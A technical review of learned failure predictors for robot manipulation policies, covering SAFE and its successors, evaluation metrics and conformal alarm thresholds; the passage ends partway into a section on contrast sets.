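# Learned failure predictors for robot policies and their combination with vision-language models

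## What a robot failure predictor does and how it is scored

A robot policy is a learned model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Such policies can do tasks like folding towels and stacking blocks, but they often fail, and an ordinary policy gives no signal when an attempt has gone wrong. A failure predictor is a separate model that runs alongside the policy and outputs a number, the failure score, at each step. The score should be high when the attempt is heading for failure. If it crosses a threshold, an alarm goes off, and the robot can stop, back up or ask a person for help. Predictors are most needed on unfamiliar tasks, where policies fail more often. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a predictor of the same name, reports that recent general-purpose policies have success rates of up to 80 to 90% on tasks from their training and 30 to 60% on other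 tasks.

### One rollout, three different jobs

A robot arm that has to put a pot on a stove might use a vision-language-action model (VLA) as its policy. A VLA is a model pretrained on images and text, then trained further to output robot actions. At each call, it receives the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current state, and returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The arm carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the VLA computes a new one from fresh images. The share of each chunk that the robot executes varies. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) ran a block-sorting policy with chunks of eight actions, and the robot executed four before the next call.

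A rollout is the whole attempt, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. In this one, the arm grasps the pot and lifts it, but the pot slips out of the gripper halfway to the stove. The step at which it slips is the failure onset. The policy keeps producing chunks, and the arm may well perform the placing movement with an empty gripper. *SAFE* shows similar simulated rollouts, in which two VLAs missed the grasp and still went on to the placing action.

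Onset is sometimes harder to identify than it is with a falling pot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates six failures of one policy whose only task was to put a square on a peg. The square slipped out early, slipped out late, ended up on the peg at one of three wrong tilts, or never left the table. The label on a failed rollout usually records only that it failed, so finding the onset requires someone to watch the rollout and mark the step by hand.

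The literature uses "failure detection" for three different things. In the pot rollout, predicting the failure means raising an alarm before the pot slips, perhaps because the grip is off centre, while the arm can still set the pot down. Detecting the failure means raising the alarm after the slip but during the rollout, so that the arm does not go on to knock something over. Judging a finished recording means deciding from the complete video whether the task succeeded. This comes too late to save the pot, but the judgment can still be used to reward the policy in further training, filter training data, or rank policies.

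Formal definitions barely distinguish failure prediction from failure detection. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) defines failure detection as classifying, at the earliest possible step, whether the policy will fail if it continues to the time limit. Römer and colleagues define failure prediction in nearly the same way. Yet Agia also states that the dissertation's own monitor is designed to catch failures as they occur, not to foresee them. The distinction depends on whether the alarm comes before or after the failure begins, so a claim of early warning is hard to check unless someone has marked when the failures begin.

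Some failures also cannot be predicted at the start. In a rope-folding task, Römer and colleagues rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera images did not show this change. The problem appeared only several steps later, when the robot had laid one end down and the rope sprang back.

### What a predictor reads and what it learns from

A predictor can read the policy's internal activations, the vectors that the network computes on its way from images to actions. This adds little computation because the policy computes them anyway, and *SAFE* reports an overhead of less than a millisecond. A predictor can instead use the actions, for example by drawing several action chunks for the same images and measuring how much they disagree. The extra draws slow down a large model. In the *SAFE* experiments, drawing ten chunks instead of one made one VLA 1.52 times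 slower and another 2.21 times slower.

Predictors can also take camera images as input, usually compressed by an encoder. The score then measures how much these images differ from those of successful rollouts. Finally, some predictors use a world model, which predicts future observations (or a compressed form of them) from the current state and the planned actions. *Foresight* (2026) computes its failure score from the internal representations of such a model.

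Of the nine scoring methods that Xu and colleagues compared, five use only observations, two use only actions and two use both. Römer and colleagues argue that what happens next depends on the actions, so a score based only on images can miss warning signs in the action distribution. A score based only on actions could also miss a failure if the policy produces smooth, consistent actions toward the wrong location.

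Predictors differ more sharply in their training data. Many learn only from successes and treat a large departure from them as a sign of failure. This is practical because demonstrations for imitation learning are already successes, while failures are expensive to collect, sometimes dangerous, and too varied to list. Xu and colleagues add that a classifier trained on one set of failures may not recognise other kinds.

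The objection to learning only from successes is that an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily a failure. A VLA is meant to take on new tasks, and these look out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data, even when the robot succeeds. *SAFE* gives this reason for training on both successful and failed rollouts. Learning only from successes suits a policy that does one job in one place, but a generalist policy needs a predictor that can tell novelty from failure, and failed rollouts are the most direct source of that information.

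Such predictors do not transfer well, whatever they learn from. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) distinguishes monitors that depend on one policy and its architecture from detectors that need only a recording and the instruction, and can therefore in principle work with any robot. A general vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text, is the natural candidate for such a detector. Its training has already covered everyday objects such as pots and stoves, and it can be applied to a new task by changing a sentence in the prompt, without further training.

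A general VLM is slow and has little grounding in low-level control. In Agia's 2024 experiments, GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer a question about a video. Newer models may well be faster, but they would have to be 14,000 times faster to answer in a millisecond. Agia also found that the VLM had difficulty detecting jittery movement, which is visually subtle. A gripper that looks closed without touching anything is a similar case, and the best of the thirteen VLM-based detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. A learned predictor is faster but narrower than a VLM, so several groups have built hybrids in which both contribute to the judgment.

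### Counting hits, false alarms and time

Suppose a team runs the pot task 100 times. The policy fails 60 times and succeeds 40 times. The predictor raises an alarm on 48 of the failures and 6 of the successes.

The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the predictor raises an alarm, here 48/60 = 0.80. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises an alarm, here 6/40 = 0.15. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on failures (0.80) and the accuracy on successes (1 − 0.15 = 0.85), which is 0.825.

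Plain accuracy would be 82 out of 100, almost the same as the balanced accuracy. The two can differ much more when most rollouts have the same outcome. If 90 of the 100 rollouts had failed, a predictor that always raises the alarm would have a plain accuracy of 0.90 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance. Neither measure gives the probability that a given alarm is right, because that also depends on how often the policy fails.

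A successful rollout counts as a false alarm if its score rises above the threshold for a single step, even if it drops back immediately. Whether it counts therefore depends only on its highest score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses this maximum but needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random failure has a higher score than a random success. The 60 failures and 40 successes form 2,400 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.80 means that the failure has the higher score in 1,920 of them (ties count half). Chance is again 0.5. A high AUROC means that the score separates failures from successes well, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether the high scores came early enough to be useful.

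A predictor can also score well just by counting steps. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, the simulator ends a rollout as soon as the task succeeds but lets a failed rollout run to the time limit, so the step count alone would separate successes from failures perfectly. For its main comparison in simulation, *SAFE* therefore compares all scores for each task at the length of that task's shortest rollout.

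Detection time is the step of the first alarm, usually expressed as a fraction of the rollout, averaged over failed rollouts. Papers differ on whether the average includes missed failures. If the 48 alarms in the example come 40% of the way through on average, Römer and colleagues would report 0.40, because they average only over the failures their predictor caught. *SAFE* would report 0.52 for the same alarms, because it also includes the missed failures and gives each a detection time of 1. Both definitions measure time from the start of the rollout, not from the onset of the failure, so 0.40 could be well before the pot slips or well after it.

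Raising alarms earlier reduces accuracy. Lowering the threshold makes some alarms come earlier and none later, but it also causes false alarms on more successful rollouts. And until something has started to go wrong, a rollout that will fail can look exactly like one that will succeed, so no threshold can separate them. *SAFE* therefore plots balanced accuracy against detection time over a range of thresholds instead of reporting a single value of each.

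Römer and colleagues point out that each measure can be gamed on its own. Waiting until the last step gives excellent accuracy but no warning, and flagging every rollout at the first step gives a perfect detection time. They propose timestep-wise accuracy, in which a caught failure counts as 1 minus its detection time. The example then scores (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.85)/2 = 0.665 instead of 0.825. The rule rightly penalizes both tricks, giving each a score of 0.5, but it also fixes how earliness is weighed against accuracy. That weighting won't suit every user, since a surgical robot and a warehouse picker, for example, have different reasons to stop.

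### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A failure score of 0.7 can't be interpreted without a threshold. Most predictors in this field set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses calibration rollouts to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level. The simplest version works as follows, with 19 successful rollouts and a target false alarm rate of 10%.

1. Collect the 19 successful rollouts and keep them out of the predictor's training data.
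2. Compute the failure score at every step of each rollout and keep only the maximum.
3. Sort the 19 maxima. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18 (round up if the result is not a whole number), and take the 18th smallest maximum as the threshold.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds this threshold.

The reasoning behind the rule starts by adding one new successful rollout, which brings the number of maxima to 20. If nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%. This result doesn't depend on how the predictor works or on the shape of the score distribution.

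The general rule sets the threshold at the maximum with rank (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where M is the number of calibration rollouts and δ the target. It gives no usable threshold when M is too small. Römer and colleagues had ten successful rollouts for each of their two real-robot tasks. Under this rule, ten are just enough for a 10% target, with the largest maximum as the threshold, while a 5% target needs at least 19. They trained and calibrated on the same rollouts, which worked well in their experiments, but they concede that the guarantee strictly requires separate sets.

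The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn, and the rate for a particular set of 19 can be much higher. The true false alarm rate exceeds 20% whenever at least 18 of the 19 maxima fall in the lower four fifths of the distribution, which has a chance of about 8% under the binomial formula. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces the effect of chance by splitting the successful rollouts in half at random 32 times, computing a threshold from one half each time and averaging the results.

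The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a score made of random numbers would satisfy it. A similar guarantee about catching failures would require failed rollouts for calibration, as Agia notes. With a false-alarm target of 10%, a successful rollout has a 90% probability of raising no alarm. *SAFE* and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describe this figure, one minus the target, as the "nominal confidence" with which an alarm marks a failure, but it is not the probability that the alarm is correct.

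The argument depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of values does not depend on their order. Successive steps of one rollout violate this assumption, since the pot's position now depends on its position a moment ago. Reducing each rollout to a single maximum avoids the problem, because then only whole rollouts have to be exchangeable.

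Even whole rollouts are often not exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings and different operator behaviour as reasons why conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. They also do not strictly hold when a policy runs in a new kitchen, and false alarm rates can then exceed the target.

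A constant threshold has another drawback, even when the assumption holds. Failure scores rise and fall during a normal rollout. They may be low while the arm moves through free space and jump when it grasps an object. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal peak, so it misses scores that are below that peak but unusually high for their point in the rollout.

Functional conformal prediction replaces a constant threshold with one that varies over time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) follows the method of Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, which divides the calibration rollouts into two groups. Group A is used to compute the mean score at each step, μ(t), and a modulation function, σ(t), which sets how the width of the band around the mean varies over time. If σ(t) is constant, the threshold stays a fixed distance above the mean. In the other version, the band widens at steps where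 the scores of successful demonstrations vary more.

Group B then fixes the overall width. For each rollout in B, with scores s(t), compute

R = the maximum over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t),

the largest excess over the mean in units of the normal spread. Take the quantile q of these values that matches the target, in the same way as before. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + q·σ(t), and the alarm sounds at the first step where the score exceeds it.

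Suppose q is 2. In free space, the mean score is 0.20 and the spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.30. During the grasp, the mean is 0.50 and the spread is 0.15, so the threshold is 0.80. A score of 0.45 in free space raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold high enough for the grasp.

Using two groups keeps the width from depending on the rollouts that define the centre. The formulas in *Foresight* use a single calibration set for both, which saves data but means the proof no longer holds exactly. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* keeps the split and also drops the most extreme rollouts in group A before computing the width, so that one clumsy success does not widen the band for all later rollouts.

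Taking the maximum over the whole rollout is what makes the guarantee hold for the whole rollout. It is tempting to skip this and set a separate 10% limit at every step. But with dozens of steps, far more than 10% of successful rollouts can then cross the limit somewhere. Römer and colleagues tried all three kinds of threshold on their own predictor, with targets between 1% and 10%, and averaged the results over five tasks:

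| Threshold | True positive rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Functional band | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Separate limit at each step (no guarantee) | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The functional band caught more failures than the constant threshold, with a slightly higher false alarm rate. The separate limits were much faster and caught nearly every failure, but they also raised an alarm on about one in three successful rollouts, and their balanced accuracy matched the band's. Even the two thresholds with a guarantee exceeded the 10% ceiling. This does not contradict the theorem, because most of the test rollouts used deliberately altered conditions, with different block sizes or target positions, and the calibration rollouts did not.

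## SAFE: predicting failure from the policy's internal activations

Before SAFE, a failure predictor usually covered one policy doing one task. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, built predictors of this kind with unusually strong guarantees. They ran a finished policy in thousands of simulated environments, recorded whether each attempt failed, and trained a neural network to predict that outcome from the camera images. One policy flew a small drone between obstacles, and its predictor read the four latest depth images 20 times a second. The drone took about half a second to stop, so a useful alarm had to come at least ten images before the crash.

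The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a learned model on new data. Training produces a probability distribution over networks, and each test draws one network from it at random. With N training environments, the bound is

expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

KL measures how far training moved the distribution from a starting distribution, which Farid and colleagues fitted on separate environments. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments. Even if KL is zero and δ is 0.01, the square root is 0.195 for 100 environments and 0.022 for 10,000. A useful bound therefore requires thousands of attempts, which in practice have to be run in simulation.

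In return, the bound holds for nearly every individual training set, whereas a conformal guarantee on the false alarm rate holds only on average over calibration sets. Farid and colleagues also derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, because a predictor can have low total error and still do badly on the rarer outcome. In their toy example, once 87.5% of attempts succeed, the predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm.

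The drone policy crashed in 25.3% of simulated environments. Its failure predictor had a guaranteed error of at most 12.8% and a measured error of 10.1% in simulation, and it was wrong once in 15 real flights, with a false alarm. In a harder setting, with obstacles hidden behind other obstacles, the guaranteed maximum was 15.4%, the simulated error was 12.5%, and the predictor was wrong twice in 15 real flights, both times with false alarms.

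In tests of a robot arm grasping mugs, the error rate was slightly above the 13.0% bound in one of three real settings, with 4 errors in 30 trials (13.3%). Thirty trials are too few to show that the bound fails in that setting. The guarantee also does not cover real settings, because it applies only to new environments from the same distribution as the training environments, which were simulated.

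The predictor also applies only to the policy whose attempts it was trained on. That is a serious restriction for a VLA, which faces a new task whenever someone types a new instruction. Qiao Gu and six colleagues designed *SAFE* to train one predictor on rollouts from several tasks and apply it to other tasks without collecting more data.

### The failure zone

SAFE started from an observation about π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The SAFE team ran π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and saved its internal activations. They plotted these with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points in two dimensions while keeping similar vectors close together. Activations from failing rollouts clustered in one region regardless of the task, and the team called this region the "failure zone".

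In one rollout, the robot dropped a pot halfway through. The activations stayed outside the zone until the drop and then moved into it, while those of a successful rollout stayed outside throughout. t-SNE did not use the success labels, so the grouping came from the activations themselves.

*SAFE* notes that π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO in one way: its actions become unstable, and the arm moves into odd positions outside the camera's view. A scene without the arm may look much the same to the policy in every task, so the activations could cluster even if they recorded little more than what the camera saw. The clustering therefore may not reflect a general internal representation of failure.

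The plots for other settings are less tidy. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, tends to freeze or shake partway through a task, and its failures form many small clumps instead of one zone. For π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, the plot doesn't clearly separate successes from failures. There may still be a usable signal, because a trained model can find structure that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show, but the evidence for SAFE has to come from its measured accuracy.

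### From activations to a failure score

SAFE is a probe, a small model trained to predict one property (here, coming failure) from another model's activations. It uses vectors from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA converts them into actions. Each call to the VLA produces many of these vectors. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output actions as a sequence of tokens, discrete symbols like a language model's word pieces, with one vector per token. π0 starts from random noise and refines a whole action chunk over several passes, with one vector per future action in each pass.

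The probe needs a single vector, e_t, for each call. SAFE considers four ways to get it: keep the first vector, keep the last, average them all, or concatenate the first and last. π0 requires this choice twice, once across the actions in the chunk and once across the passes. The simulation experiments use whichever option gave the best AUROC on validation rollouts, and the real-robot experiments use the average.

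SAFE comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP uses a multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network, with two layers. It maps each e_t to a number p_t between 0 and 1 without regard to earlier steps. The failure score is the running total:

s_t = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t.

This score can only rise. If p is 0.1 for ten steps and 0.9 for the next five, the score climbs slowly to 1.0 and then quickly to 5.5. The score also rises during normal rollouts, so SAFE-MLP needs a threshold that changes over time.

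The training loss is the sum of t − s_t over all steps of a failed rollout, and the sum of s_t over all steps of a successful one. Training thus pushes p towards 1 in failures and towards 0 in successes. Because s_t is a running total, early steps have more weight. In a rollout of T steps, p_1 counts T times in the loss and p_T counts once. The loss is therefore lower for a predictor that separates failures from successes early.

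SAFE-LSTM uses a one-layer long short-term memory network, which carries information from one step to the next, so its score can depend on the order of events. The score at step t, s_t, stays between 0 and 1 and can fall after rising. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −ln s_t at each step of a failed rollout and −ln(1 − s_t) at each step of a successful one. A score of 0.9 at one step adds 0.11 to the loss in a failed rollout and 2.30 in a successful one.

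The team kept both networks small to limit overfitting, and they gave more weight to whichever outcome was rarer in the training data. Training either network typically takes less than a minute on one GPU.

### One label per rollout

Each training rollout has a single label, failed or succeeded, so labelling takes little effort. But every step gets its rollout's label, so a good grasp counts as a failure if the pot slips ten seconds later and as a success if the rollout succeeds.

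The two versions handle this conflict differently. Under cross-entropy, the best score for an ambiguous step is roughly the weighted share of similar steps that came from failed rollouts. The MLP's loss is linear in p, so the best value of p is close to 0 or 1, depending on whether failure or success carries more weight among similar steps. SAFE's successors use finer labels to try to remove the conflict.

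*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold with a functional conformal band computed from successful validation rollouts. The team had already used those rollouts to choose the pooling method and learning rate, so the conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds, though the effect is probably small. A larger problem is that the rollouts come only from training tasks, while SAFE is meant for new tasks.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen tasks

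In each experiment, the team set some tasks aside as "unseen" and took the training and validation rollouts from the remaining "seen" tasks. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 each ran 50 rollouts on each of the ten tasks, with success rates of 53.7%, 60.2% and 85.2%, respectively. For each policy, the seven seen tasks provided 210 rollouts for training and 140 for validation, and the three unseen tasks provided 150 for testing.

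SimplerEnv is a simulator that closely recreates the scenes of real robot datasets. There, a reimplementation of π0 made 100 attempts at each of four tasks on each of two robots, and the team held out one task per robot. On the real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, 780 rollouts in all, and held out three tasks. They repeated the simulated experiments with three random splits of the tasks and the real-robot experiment with five.

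The preprint of *SAFE* gives these AUROC values:

| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Best baseline, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 | 0.752 |
| π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.747 |
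| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 | 0.603 |

In simulation, SAFE-MLP's average score drops modestly, from 0.81 on seen tasks to 0.78 on unseen ones, and with OpenVLA it does not drop. On the real arm, the score drops from 0.87 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

The scores on seen tasks are somewhat inflated because the team tuned each method on the same validation rollouts used to compute them, which may explain part of the drop on unseen tasks. The simulated tests are also easier than the word "unseen" suggests, since it means only that the predictor had no rollouts from those tasks. The LIBERO policies had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so their training presumably included the held-out tasks.

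The Franka test is closer to the situation that motivates SAFE, in which a VLA is given an unfamiliar task. The test used π0-FAST trained on DROID, a large dataset of real robot demonstrations, and the team added no demonstrations of their own. SAFE transferred worst in this setting. The team thinks this is because the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

In addition to the Franka result, the *SAFE* conference slides include real-robot evidence from OpenVLA on a WidowX arm. The *SAFE* code repository offers the rollouts from both arms for download.

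### Comparison with other predictors

The weakest baselines use token uncertainty as a warning sign of failure. Uncertainty is high when the policy assigns low probability to the tokens it generates or spreads probability over many alternatives. These baselines averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on unseen tasks in simulation. They apply only to OpenVLA and π0-FAST, because π0 doesn't generate tokens.

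Sample-consistency baselines measure how much ten action chunks generated for the same images disagree. They work better, averaging 0.62 to 0.71. Another group of baselines measures whether successive chunks agree where they overlap. The version that needs only one chunk per call averaged 0.74, but this average excludes OpenVLA because it outputs one action at a time.

The remaining baselines use the same activations as SAFE. One group stores activations from past successes and failures, and scores a new vector by its distance from the successes minus its distance from the failures. The best method in this group measures the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between vectors, to the new vector's nearest neighbours. It averaged 0.74 on unseen simulated tasks without training any network, so a simple lookup can recover much of the signal.

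The team also adapted RND and LogpZO, the two learned OOD detectors that did best in the single-task comparison by Xu and colleagues. They trained one copy of each on successes and another on failures, and used the difference between the two scores. On unseen tasks, RND averaged 0.66 and LogpZO 0.71. The adapted detectors had the same failure data as SAFE, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test does not cover the original versions.

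SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78, four points higher than the nearest-neighbour method. Most of this lead comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP scored 0.85 and the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.71. For π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO, a baseline that draws ten action chunks did slightly better on unseen tasks than either version of SAFE. But baselines of this kind slow the policy down, and the team considered them impractical on the real arm. SAFE-MLP beat the best baseline tested on the arm by four points, while SAFE-LSTM scored lower than that baseline.

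The results also depend heavily on which tasks the team held out. The standard deviation of SAFE-MLP's AUROC on unseen tasks across splits ranges from 0.05 to 0.12, so a four-point lead over a handful of splits is at most suggestive evidence that one method is better. The evidence that SAFE transfers to new simulated tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it beats every alternative.

The experiments show that the activations contain information about failure that carries over to new tasks. But none of the baselines trains an equally small network on ordinary image features with the same success and failure labels, so the experiments don't show whether the camera images would have worked just as well. This matters because images are available with any policy.

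### How early the alarms come

The team also watched the failed rollouts, marked when each one went wrong, and compared these times with SAFE-MLP's alarms at a target false alarm rate of 15%. For both π0 and π0-FAST, *SAFE* reports alarms before the human mark. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step.

An alarm raised after one step can reflect only the starting scene, the instruction and the policy's first plan, because the robot has hardly moved. It might still be useful, since the robot could ask for help before touching anything. But it may be based on how often this kind of task fails rather than on a problem in this particular attempt.

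The human annotators also tended to mark failures late. When a policy froze or kept missing a grasp, they waited a few seconds or a few retries before marking a failure, because the robot might have recovered. When a plausible attempt ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout. An alarm at the second missed grasp could therefore count as a prediction. In the team's two examples of failures on the Franka arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or after the object had slipped from the gripper, so it detected the failures but did not predict them.

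The team varied the target false alarm rate to measure the trade-off between balanced accuracy and detection time on unseen tasks. SAFE did best for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for the π0 reimplementation on SimplerEnv, and it roughly matched the best baseline in the other two simulated settings. Its false alarm rate stayed close to the target in the two settings where it did best, but exceeded the target in the other three, including the real arm. The baselines had similar trouble, as one would expect when the calibration rollouts come from different tasks.

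### What SAFE requires

SAFE needs the activations from the policy's last layer. These are easy to get from open models such as the ones in these experiments, but if a policy is available only through a remote service, the provider would have to expose them. The predictor of Farid and colleagues needs only camera images. SAFE uses the whole pooled activation vector, while some later monitors use sparse features found in it.

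SAFE also needs recorded failures. Generating these in simulation takes little more than computing time, but the team had to collect 390 of them on the Franka arm. No experiment trains SAFE on some kinds of failure and tests it on another, so it is unclear how varied the recordings must be.

Each policy needs its own predictor because its activations have their own layout. Even the two π0 models on SimplerEnv, which share a design but were trained separately for each robot, required separate predictors. Fitting a new probe takes about a minute, so most of the effort goes into collecting new rollouts. Further training of a policy also changes its activations, so it is safest to assume that the probe then needs new data too. Transfer from simulation to real robots would avoid much of this data collection, but *SAFE* lists both this and transfer between different robots as open questions.

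## Successors to SAFE: finer labels, changed conditions and earlier warnings

SAFE's labels mark even the good early steps of a failed rollout as failures. Two methods from 2026 try to address this problem. Hide-and-Seek keeps the single label per rollout and changes the loss, while FailureSpot adds step-level labels for a small number of rollouts.

### Letting the loss find the failure

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a one-layer LSTM on the policy's activations, much like SAFE-LSTM, with a loss in two parts. The first part takes one failed and one successful rollout and compares only their highest scores:

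L_inter = max(0, m_r − highest failed score + highest successful score).

Here m_r is a margin. Suppose the failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the successful one peaks at 0.4 during an awkward but harmless grasp. With a margin of 1.0, the loss is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. Training reduces it by raising the 0.8 and lowering the 0.4. The low scores at the start of the failed rollout don't enter the formula, so the network isn't trained to treat those steps as failures. Comparing only the highest scores also suits a constant alarm threshold, because whether a rollout triggers the alarm depends only on its highest score.

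The second part of the loss shapes the remaining scores. It takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the presumed start of the failure, which is the fourth step in the example. The mean score from that step on should exceed the mean before it by a second margin. In the example, the means are 0.75 and 0.13, which differ by more than a margin of 0.5, so this part adds nothing to the loss.

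The presumed onset is meaningless until the first part has given the scores some structure. Park and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 0.58 for OpenVLA and 0.60 for π0 when they trained with the second part alone, 0.83 and 0.86 with the first part alone, and 0.84 and 0.89 with both.

The comparison with SAFE covers two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, and a real xArm 6. It also includes π0.5, a later VLA from the makers of π0. These are the balanced accuracies on unseen tasks, averaged over false-alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25%:

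| Policy and setting | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.609 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.484 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

Hide-and-Seek beats SAFE-MLP by 6 to 12 points. Its lead over simpler methods is sometimes smaller. On VLABench, for example, a nearest-neighbour lookup in the same activations reached 0.704. On LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek also outscored SAFE-MLP on a measure that also penalizes late alarms, by 0.663 to 0.590 for OpenVLA and 0.705 to 0.648 for π0.

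It is harder to say how much of this gain comes from fixing the labels. Park and colleagues trained a control with the same setup, except that every step got the rollout's label, and its accuracy was about 19 points lower for both policies. But the control scored only about 0.65 for OpenVLA, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, while SAFE-MLP scored 0.80 with the same coarse labels. The control was a poor version of whole-rollout labelling, so the 19-point gap overstates the benefit of fixing the labels. The new loss also seems to need a network with memory. With a feed-forward network in place of the LSTM, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.77 for OpenVLA and 0.74 for π0, lower than SAFE-MLP on both.

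### Adding a few step-level labels

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) presents a two-stage method that requires someone to mark when failures begin, but is designed to keep that work small.

In the first stage, a formula uses the policy's actions to compute a rough failure label for each step. It combines three signals: how far the new action chunk differs from the unexecuted part of the previous one, the average size of the actions in the whole chunk, and the average size of the actions the robot executes. The formula adds a moving average to each signal, takes a weighted sum, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A small network then learns to predict this label from the policy's activations.

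In the second stage, the method picks the rollouts on which the network is least certain, those where its scores stay closest to 0.5 on average. A person marks the steps at which the robot went wrong, and the network trains further on these marks. The team used 150 rollouts from three seen LIBERO-10 tasks and marked at most 23 of them. They tested on the other seven tasks, which were unseen in training.

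Ma and colleagues report AUROC for whole rollouts and for single steps, where it measures how well a detector's score separates steps at which the robot is failing from normal ones. For π0 on unseen tasks, FailureSpot scored 0.91 for steps and 0.82 for rollouts, compared with SAFE-MLP's 0.77 and 0.68. For π0-FAST, it improved on the better SAFE version, from 0.82 to 0.86 for steps and from 0.73 to 0.83 for rollouts, although the adapted LogpZO detector already reached 0.81 for rollouts. It did not improve on SAFE for OpenVLA, where the better FailureSpot version scored 0.67 for steps and 0.56 for rollouts, while SAFE-LSTM scored 0.68 and 0.57.

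Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA lacks a useful consistency signal because it outputs one action at a time, so successive outputs never overlap. Their ablation suggests that the automatic labels are also a problem. A network trained only on these labels had a rollout-level AUROC on unseen tasks of 0.74 for π0-FAST, but 0.38 for OpenVLA and 0.30 for π0, both worse than chance. By their account, π0-FAST tends to fail with wild swings, OpenVLA tends to freeze, and π0 keeps repeating the same failed grasp. If the weights in the formula are positive, large movements get a high failure label and a motionless robot gets a low one, so the labels would be wrong when a robot fails by freezing.

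They still helped π0 after the second stage. Starting instead from SAFE's coarse labels and then adding the same number of human marks gave a step-level AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the full method. A score that consistently ranks rollouts backwards still contains information, and a few human labels may be enough to reverse it.

The two methods have not been compared directly, and their published figures show little about which successor is better, because the baseline's score varies so much between test designs. The baseline, SAFE-MLP, had an AUROC of 0.735 for OpenVLA on unseen tasks in its original test, which used seven training tasks, and 0.545 in the FailureSpot test, which used three.

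### Clutter, new objects and reworded instructions

Better labels don't help much if the threshold was set under conditions that differ from those the robot faces in use. SAFE sets its threshold using familiar scenes, and clutter can change the activations enough to push a successful rollout's scores above it.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with contrast sets. A contrast set starts from a familiar task and changes part of the scene or the wording while keeping the goal the same. The policy then runs again under the changed condition, so each new rollout has its own actions and outcome.

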